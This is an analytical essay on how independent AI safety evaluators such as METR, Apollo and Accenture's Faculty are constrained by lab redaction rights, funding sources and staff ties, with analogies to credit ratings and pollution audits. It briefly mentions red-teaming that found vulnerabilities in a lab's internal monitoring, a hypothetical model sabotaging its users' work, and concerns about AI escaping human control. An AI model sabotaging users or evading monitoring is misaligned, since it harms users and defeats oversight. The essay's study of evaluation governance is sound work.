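Timely publication matters because a long enough delay has much the same effect as a veto. METR sent Anthropic the final versions of its May review on 27 April and published them eleven days later. If Anthropic had taken six months to check the text for secrets, METR's criticisms would have appeared long after people had moved on to newer models. Disclosing the limits on an evaluation would let readers distinguish an evaluator that found no problem from one that could not look for one.

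Anthropic announced its three tiers of evaluator the next day. Their publication rights are as follows.

| Tier | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes SecureBio | Yes | Anthropic can make any cut a condition of approval |
| Second | No | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Third, so far only METR's embedded team | No | Similar to the second tier |

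SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, which amounts to a veto for Anthropic. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Caution is reasonable because a careless sentence about biological weapons could help someone make one. But a right to redact dangerous details would address that risk without letting Anthropic block the whole review.

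METR's embedded team has much stronger rights. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The categories CNA lists largely match those that Anthropic's staff may not share with the team, such as customer data. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

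These rights did not cover METR's November assessment of research acceleration, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

OpenAI's first agreements with embedded evaluators, signed on 16 November, differ by evaluator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

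Apollo has also accepted an unusual limit on what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. It must first establish a finding independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This could make reports more reliable, because OpenAI would find it harder to disown a formal statement than a remark by one engineer. But it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation when an employee describes something embarrassing that Apollo can't prove independently.

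Transluce's initial terms are stricter. According to thezvi, it cannot share results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public. Outsiders know least about these models, and readers will have no way to tell whether Transluce found them safe or alarming.

Publication rights also cover only what the evaluator has seen, so a lab has no need to redact a document it never shared. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

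### The case for secrecy and the case for checking

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. When McCandlish defended the redactions in November, he added that rivals could use the details to develop AI faster.

A lab has a convincing security reason to keep a weakness secret until it is fixed. METR's *Updates* records that staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anyone who knew about these before OpenAI fixed them could try to exploit them. Once a lab has fixed a weakness, it has much less reason to keep it secret.

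Trade secrets are a harder case, because a lab would show evaluators much less if it expected everything it showed them to become public. Anthropic is already reluctant to show METR's embedded team the architecture of its models, because evaluators may also work for other companies. An evaluator that can't publish everything it sees can still warn readers when the unpublished evidence supports a different conclusion. METR gave such a warning in November, when it reported that Anthropic's private estimate of acceleration was closer to the company's threshold than the public wording suggested.

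The argument about rivals is strongest for information about how a lab made an advance, and weaker for the size of the advance.

The same information can be valuable to competitors and necessary for judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Labs can also choose which secrets to reveal. A lab might publish a test result that makes its model look safe while withholding a worse one from the same set of tests. This would mislead readers even though both results had really been confidential.

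*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that evaluators currently have to justify in advance why "every scrap of information" they want to share is relevant, which is often impossible because the science of AI alignment is so immature. The same objection applies to METR's materiality criterion. METR can only check whether a hidden passage bears on disagreements it already has, but another researcher who read the passage might think of a new one.

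Labs have good reason to withhold instructions that would help someone attack or copy their systems, but much less reason to withhold the evidence behind a public claim that those systems are safe. If a lab tells the public that a risk is low, it should at least let an evaluator describe the withheld evidence and report how strongly it supports the claim.

### Partial remedies

A second evaluator could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short verdict. This would have been especially useful for METR's acceleration estimate, where different reasonable analyses gave very different answers. Another team might have concluded from the same data that the pace had risen by half instead of doubling. But if the lab chose the second evaluator, or if that evaluator shared METR's assumptions, its agreement would be weak evidence. A second evaluator would also be one more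 organisation that could leak the lab's secrets.

Labs could also give full reports to a government. METR has proposed a version of this, in which some information would go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Unlike evaluators, governments can act on what they read. But officials may lack the expertise to assess the evidence, and an administration that opposes slowing AI down may ignore a report that supports doing so. METR also acknowledges that disclosure requirements could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. That would be harder if outsiders decided what to test and did the testing.

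Some secrets lose their value with time, so a lab could agree to release redacted passages after, say, a year. AI progresses fast enough that many details of how a lab trained a model in 2026 may be of little use to competitors by late 2027. The release would come too late to affect the decision to use that model, but outsiders could check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well. An evaluator that expected this check would have more reason to be careful. Delay wouldn't work for information that stays dangerous, such as how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. The lab would also have to commit to a release date before it knew what the evaluator had found.

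When a redaction is disputed, an independent referee could read the passage, hear from both sides and decide whether the public should see it. Under the October terms, METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but Anthropic has the final decision, and readers can't judge a complaint about a passage they haven't seen. Complaining in public may also strain a relationship METR depends on. Sending a dispute to a referee would be less awkward, especially if both sides expected to do so regularly.

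METR's four criteria would give the referee a reasonable starting point, but someone would have to decide which side has the burden of proof. Evaluators now have to show why a passage should be public. If the lab instead had to show what harm would come from publishing each passage it wants cut, the evaluator would no longer need to know in advance which details will turn out to matter.

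## Who pays the evaluator

Somebody has to pay the evaluators, and would also have to pay a referee for disputed redactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that real third-party evaluation needs independence "financially and otherwise". He imagined an auditor wondering "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

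That depends on who could stop paying.

| Source of money | Who can reward or punish the evaluator | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors, by giving more or less | METR |
| Fees from the assessed lab | The lab, by renewing the contract or ending it | Accenture at Anthropic; Apollo Research as a general rule |
| A pooled levy on the industry | Whoever runs the fund, and the labs jointly if they can cut their contributions | Still a proposal |
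| Government money | The politicians and officials who set budgets | The UK AI Security Institute; METR for part of its income |

Every source of funding gives someone influence over the evaluator. That influence does the least harm when the payer wants an accurate answer, or when no single payer could hurt the evaluator much by withdrawing its money.

### METR's donors

METR gets most of its money from donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. According to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

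METR's first large funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

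METR's *Why donate?* adds that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction, which also rules out giving through an intermediary. METR used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of its funding.

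The present rule mentions employees but not outside investors, who may gain just as much from a favourable report. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports David Sacks's criticism, which was partly about investors, alongside METR's statement that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That statement doesn't address investors. METR names many of its donors, so outsiders can look for connections, but they can't easily find out who owns shares in a private company. Having many donors also protects METR only if one or two of them don't supply most of the money, and the list doesn't give amounts.

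METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, CNBC reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, although donors may pay the commitments over several years. METR plans to spend the money on work including tracking recursive self-improvement, evaluating labs' monitoring and investigating incidents. It needs a lot of money partly because it competes with the labs for staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, given how quickly pay at AI companies was rising.

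Donors can also bias an evaluator, though probably in the opposite direction from the labs. Many of METR's donors presumably give because they worry about advanced AI, and some might give elsewhere if METR kept finding little to worry about. METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this bias, since METR agreed with the company five times that the catastrophic risk was low. But pressure from donors can't be relied on to cancel out pressure from labs, because donors may have more influence over which questions METR studies, while labs have more influence over what it can see and publish.

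### Apollo's case for charging

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and should model their field on larger, established industries. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, at least until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms.

There is a good case for labs paying their evaluators. The labs create the need for testing and can afford to pay for it, which would free donors to support work that no company would buy. Fees also grow with demand, whereas a charity has to persuade its donors again each time it wants to expand. Venkatasubramanian likewise thinks the field needs a viable business model.

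Apollo has four rules to limit the conflict of interest. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation, and it won't accept work that would misrepresent Apollo's research.

The first rule removes the most direct incentive, but it covers only the fee for the current report. The next contract can still depend on that report's findings, even if no one writes this down. In the invented example of an evaluator that could lose its access, softening a finding worth 10 units was worthwhile only if publishing it raised the chance of exclusion by more than 62.5 percentage points. Suppose each future assessment also brings a fee worth 2 units, on top of its original value of 4. The evaluator now risks losing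 24 units instead of 16, so softening becomes worthwhile when publication raises the chance of exclusion by more than about 42 points.

A for-profit evaluator must also satisfy its investors. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. The company can use that money to put off finding out who its customers will be, but its investors presumably expect customers to pay for its work eventually.

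### When Standard and Poor's began charging bond issuers

The history of credit ratings offers a way to test whether fees change judgements. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but bond issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

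*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares bond ratings from S&P and Moody's before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while it charged investors. After the switch, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. If S&P's ratings had risen because the bonds became safer, Moody's should have raised its ratings too, and the gap should have remained.

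S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect larger fees or because the bonds were of lower credit quality.

The study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so it doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid it. But that wouldn't obviously explain why it raised its ratings mainly where it had the most to gain.

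The same pattern in AI evaluation would be hard to notice, because an evaluator could be strict in dozens of routine reports and lenient only in the one that threatened a major launch.

Fees might influence evaluators of AI labs more than they influenced S&P. A rating agency had many issuers as customers and could afford to lose one, but an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but an evaluator that relied on embedding fees for its income would depend on a single client.

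Investors can also compare ratings with how many bonds later default. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of catastrophe from each of five models at 1%. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about 95% if the estimate is right, and about 77% if the true risk is 5%. Five uneventful releases would therefore hardly distinguish a lenient evaluator from an accurate one.

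### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

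Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. It justified this by citing the work's importance and urgency, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. METR, for example, was discussing a pilot that it would fund with its own money.

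Accenture and Anthropic have another financial tie besides the fee. In December 2025, they had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude and that Anthropic would become one of Accenture's select strategic partners.

Accenture and Anthropic sell to other companies together, which gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to look safe even if Anthropic never pressures Faculty. If Faculty found that Claude was likely to sabotage its users' work, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to their clients why they had recommended it. Arthur Andersen had a similar mix of roles at Enron, although Enron was buying Andersen's consulting for itself rather than selling to other companies with Andersen.

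On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers and others in the field published an open letter on what embedded evaluation needs in order to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains three financial conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them, and it should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

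These conditions would allow a lab to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, so the letter doesn't rule out Apollo's approach. Accenture's problem is the second condition, because a dedicated business group for a "select strategic partner" is hard to describe as insignificant. Its defenders could argue that 30,000 people are a small fraction of its workforce and that Claude is only one of many products it works with. Tom's Guide also pointed out the conflict between the partnership and the letter.

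Neither company appears to have answered this objection in public. Anthropic did not respond to CNBC's request for comment for an October article on the evaluators. In its announcement, Anthropic calls for pooled or government money to replace the direct payment later, but that would leave the joint business in place.

Accenture has some protection against pressure from Anthropic. It is large and has many other sources of income, so it could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than a small evaluator could. The evaluation deal is also non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with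 OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture would therefore have the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI. Selling both companies' models makes it less dependent on either one, but gives it a stake in businesses continuing to trust AI.

Accenture's planned $1 billion investment in evaluating AI models could make the problem worse. The company will need customers for the service, and these will mostly be the labs until somebody sets up a pooled fund or a government programme.

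### Changing who paid the auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a different way of paying auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

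The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
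- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke). In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Integrity matters, but the auditors in Gujarat behaved quite differently depending on who chose them, paid them and checked their work. This is relevant to METR, whose defenders often point to the integrity of its staff.

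The plants also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varied). The reduction was largest among the plants that polluted most, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would have achieved by itself. If nobody had checked their numbers, auditors might have kept writing down convenient ones no matter who paid them.

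### How much of this would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because a fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee without first solving a scientific problem.

Random assignment requires several evaluators qualified to do the same assessment. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now", and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A specialist in biological risks can't take over an assessment of research acceleration, and if only one organisation can do a job well, the job can't be assigned at random. Random assignment might work sooner for routine tests, which more organisations can carry out, and the pool could expand as new evaluators gained experience.

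The auditors in Gujarat could also compare their readings with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no equivalent for most of the risks they study. Anthropic says there are not yet standards even for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that could withstand deception. These levels would help readers see how thorough an audit was, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. A lab that pays for its own audit has an interest in leaving that vague.

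It is also harder to check an AI evaluator's work by repeating it. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again a few weeks later and expect a similar result, but METR's own analyses of acceleration at Anthropic gave widely different results. A much lower figure from a second team would therefore not have shown that METR was dishonest or careless.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. If nobody knows the right answer, the fund would have to reward evaluators for agreeing with a second team. Each team would then do best by guessing what the other would probably say, and an evaluator that noticed something unusual might not report it.

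Re-checks would work better on smaller factual questions. A second team could count the responses to a staff survey, rerun a sample of benchmark tasks, or confirm that monitoring covered all the computers a lab said it did. METR's objection that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", for example, didn't depend on any theory of AI risk. Random checks of such details might deter both the lab and the evaluator from carelessness and deception. They would do much less about an evaluator that got every detail right but interpreted the evidence too favorably.

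The AI Evaluator Forum letter has a more suitable remedy for disagreements over interpretation. It calls on labs to embed several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the lab's employees. Readers would at least see the range of expert opinion, though evaluators who all depended on the same lab might be biased in the same direction.

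Better reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator received them and could punish polluting plants. Changing who pays the evaluators of AI labs can't give a regulator that power, so it might make the evaluators more truthful without making the labs safer. Labs could still respond to public criticism.

### A levy or public money

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for the industry, which philanthropists could add to. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. This resembles central payment in Gujarat and would stop labs from hiring whichever evaluator they expected to be most lenient.

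A fund would protect evaluators better if labs couldn't leave it. An evaluator paid by only one lab loses all its income if that lab ends the contract. If four labs contributed equally to a fund and one left because of a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its money, but the lab couldn't make the evaluator that criticized it bear the whole loss. If the law required contributions, the lab couldn't withdraw any money.

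The labs might still have a common interest in weak evaluation. If they set the size of the levy or appointed the fund's managers, they could favour evaluators who test finished products over those who ask whether the whole industry is moving too fast. The proposal would have the nonprofit consider the industry's views. That seems sensible for technical advice, but would be dangerous if it gave labs a say over who received money. A fund also can't make labs give access to the evaluators it pays.

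A government can pay an evaluator and also compel labs to cooperate with it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has proposed government-licensed evaluators, so he has a stake in the argument, but S&P's experience gives some reason to share his concern.

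Public funding makes an evaluator dependent on government instead of on the labs. A government that hopes AI will bring economic growth may dislike an alarming report, while one that wants new powers over the industry may welcome it. Labs can also lobby the officials who set the evaluator's budget. Funding for several years at a time would help, as would money from more than one government. METR has some protection of the second kind because it receives money from British and European public bodies, and it could afford to lose the European contract, which is a small part of its income. Large sums from the US government look less likely for now. CNBC reported that President Trump had praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and intended to leave the companies to their own devices.

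As long as evaluators have different sources of money, people could compare their conclusions, much as Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared S&P with Moody's. If Faculty, paid by Anthropic, and METR, paid by donors, assessed the same claims about the same models, a consistent difference between their conclusions would be worth investigating. It wouldn't show which of the two was biased, since METR's donors may prefer alarming results. The comparison would also require both evaluators to see similar evidence and be able to publish their conclusions.

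## Staff ties, shared views and judging one's own work

An evaluator that took no money from anyone could still favour a lab. Its staff may have friends there, hope to work there, see AI much as the lab's staff do, or have helped design the policy the lab now follows. METR's critics have raised versions of all these objections, most of them since September 2026, when Amodei named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator.

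### Former colleagues and future employers

METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It would struggle to avoid this because few people outside the labs have trained a frontier model. Someone who has trained one is also more likely to notice when a lab's account leaves something out.

A former employee who was critical of a lab might judge it too harshly instead of too leniently. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

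It matters more whether a former employee still owns shares. Labs pay their staff partly in equity, and people who leave may keep some of it. If an assessor held $500,000 of a lab's shares and a harsh report would lower their value by 5%, publishing it would cost the assessor $25,000.

Hopes of a future job are harder to detect, because an evaluator may not have told anyone about them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia looked for their effects in credit ratings. They studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated, and compared those analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered, which is hard to explain by general leniency.

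The prospect of a job can also encourage good work. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Kempf found that the analysts investment banks hired had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities. A lab that wants to find its own weaknesses might likewise try to hire the evaluator who found the most. But this incentive wouldn't help with a report that threatened the lab's business, where an evaluator's independence matters most.

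METR reduces the temptation by paying well. Its *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", though these don't match the equity that labs offer. Even so, Barnes said in an interview that METR can't recruit enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

People also move between the organisations that check the labs. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, among its technical staff. This isn't improper, but a second opinion from another organisation is worth less if both organisations draw on the same few people.

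METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. That is a fair standard for an individual assessor, but it doesn't mean that nobody at METR can assess Anthropic, because a colleague's friendship is a much weaker tie than one's own.

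### METR's conflict of interest policy

METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". It bans all donations from lab employees, but the summary of its conflict of interest policy commits it only to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest.

The policy's effect depends on what METR considers possible. METR could keep a former Anthropic employee off a review of Anthropic, for instance, or it might decide that the review would suffer too much without that person and disclose the tie instead. Accountants make similar judgements, but unlike METR's staff, they hold licences they can lose and answer to professional bodies that can discipline them.

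Other organisations in the field have stricter rules on some points. Apollo Research, for example, bars assessors who have a financial interest in the lab. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, has detailed rules for similar conflicts of interest among its reporters. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning individual shares in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI, but allows broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly but may write about its competitors, and the article will disclose the marriage.

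Transformer, a newsroom, doesn't disclose friendships, while METR has disclosed its staff's social ties in general terms. But "some METR staff" could mean two people who had nothing to do with the report or the person who wrote most of it. The disclosure would be more useful if METR stated whether anyone with a close tie had drafted or approved the conclusions, which it could do without naming anyone.

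### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

Defenders of an evaluator often reply that its staff are honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether honesty is enough to prevent bias in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants read about a company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors gave a public valuation and then a private one, and the experimenters rewarded them for accuracy in the private one.

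Even in private, people who had worked for the seller still valued the company more highly than people who had worked for the buyer did. They seem to have believed their own figures, because if they had only been trying to please their clients, they would have dropped the bias once accuracy paid better.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), which Bazerman and Moore wrote with George Loewenstein, describes a similar experiment in which the two groups' private valuations differed by about 30%. It also reports a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. The auditors were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules if they imagined that the company itself had hired them.

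METR's staff don't represent Anthropic, so these experiments can't be used to estimate the staff's bias. In the first experiment the participants had a side to take, and in the second the professionals only imagined a client. Neither setting had colleagues who might object, or critics who would go through the published result line by line. The experiments do show that a person can be biased by an affiliation and sincerely deny it. They also suggest looking for bias where evidence is ambiguous, because it enters through interpretation. It could affect METR's estimate of acceleration, for which reasonable analyses gave very different answers, but not the number of people who answered a survey.

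### When disclosure makes advice worse

METR relies on disclosure for the conflicts it can't remove. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. They asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar close up sent each guesser a suggested figure. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, as did some of the advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Only some of the guessers paired with those other advisers knew about that incentive.

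| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, without the guesser knowing | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with the guesser knowing | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The guessers became more sceptical, but not enough, so their guesses still rose by $1.33, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated to make up for the guessers discounting their advice, as they expected them to.

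Later experiments found some benefits from disclosure. The advisers in the coin study could not avoid their conflict of interest, but in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Many turned it down if they would have to disclose it. In a 2019 study, Sah also found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first.

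So a duty to disclose would probably work best on ties that METR can still avoid. If METR had to report that the lead author of a review owned shares in the lab, it would almost certainly find another author. But it can't do much about its staff having friends in a small field, however fully it discloses those friendships. Unlike the guessers, though, METR's readers can examine some of its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

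### Reviewing a scheme it helped to create

METR helped invent the kind of policy that it now assesses labs against. When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its expertise and for originating the framework that inspired the policy.

This makes METR a poor judge of whether such policies work at all. To conclude that no voluntary policy could restrain a lab in a race with its rivals, METR would have to admit that one of its most influential ideas had failed, so it might find it more natural to recommend a better threshold or a clearer report. Its staff could also become so used to asking whether a lab has crossed a threshold that they seldom ask whether the threshold is in the right place.

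It is much harder to see how METR's part in the idea could distort a factual finding, such as whether Anthropic's computing power grew faster. METR has no authorship to protect there, whatever the answer is. Staff who worked on the original idea might even be stricter with a lab that weakens its policy, out of pride in that work. An evaluator's earlier work on a subject can also count against the lab, as when METR drew on its own research to discount Anthropic's staff survey.

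A subtler kind of self-review arises whenever METR gives a lab advice. In the 2025 pilot, for example, METR reviewed a report that Anthropic had partly rewritten to meet METR's objections. Suppose METR's published recommendations for assessing the risk of losing control of models omit a danger, and a lab follows them exactly. Even if everyone were honest and strict, METR would probably miss the danger again when it assessed the lab, because the same people would be working from the same list.

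METR contributed to AEF-1, a standard by which people judge evaluators. Its compliance with AEF-1 is therefore weaker evidence of good practice than compliance with a standard it did not help develop.

### David Sacks's criticism

David Sacks, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a former Trump AI czar, had attacked Anthropic long before the argument about METR. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets the rules, or the people who enforce them, to serve its own interests. After Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Sacks publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors around Anthropic. If his earlier accusation were right, METR would be an evaluator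 that Anthropic had chosen from among its friends.

The writer Kevin Bass made a more specific allegation in September 2026, in a post that had almost 5 million views within days. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises the allegation but does not verify it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares through a charitable vehicle. Bass claims that these shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Favourable safety reviews from METR would then raise the value of shares that help to fund it.

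Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that they brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter was unconvinced, noting that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz's answer addresses the suggestion that he was enriching himself, but a foundation with valuable Anthropic shares would still have more to give away if the company did well. Bass's argument is weaker on the link between the funders and METR. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is not complete. Even if some of METR's money did come from them, its staff would have to know about it, care and change their findings because of it, and Protos reports no evidence that this happened.

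In its defence, METR cites its refusal of lab money, and its president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", as Business Standard reports. Neither point shows whether people who share so much of their professional world with Anthropic can judge it as outsiders would.

### A shared belief is not a conflict of interest

Albergotti disagrees with Sacks about motives. He thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say, and that the dispute is a real philosophical disagreement about what AI is and where it is heading. If he is right, the connection between METR and Anthropic may be largely a shared belief. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings.

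A belief can bias someone's judgement, but it isn't a conflict of interest. A climate scientist who owns a solar company has a conflict when measuring temperatures, because they gain from a high reading whether or not it is true. A scientist who only expects the planet to warm gains nothing from a wrong reading, and better data can change their mind. The owner can remove the conflict by selling the company, but an employer can't require a researcher to give up an honest opinion, and anyone who knows enough to assess a frontier lab will have opinions about AI.

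The distinction blurs when a career depends on the belief. METR exists because some people thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, and it would lose much of its purpose if everyone agreed that AI would not be. The same is true of a sceptic who has spent ten years calling the danger exaggerated.

Shared beliefs and lab ties can also bias an evaluator in different directions, so critics may disagree about whether a finding shows bias or independence. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This contradicted Anthropic, which counts against the theory that METR protects the company. But it also made AI development sound more alarming, as Sacks would expect from both organisations. The finding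 therefore can't settle which view of METR is right, although METR's surprise at the result suggests that its fears didn't determine it.

Shared beliefs probably affect what METR studies more than what it concludes. Anthropic and METR both worry a great deal about models escaping human control. A team of labour economists or privacy lawyers with the same access would have asked different questions, and might have found problems that neither organisation was looking for.

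### The worry that evaluators are too accommodating

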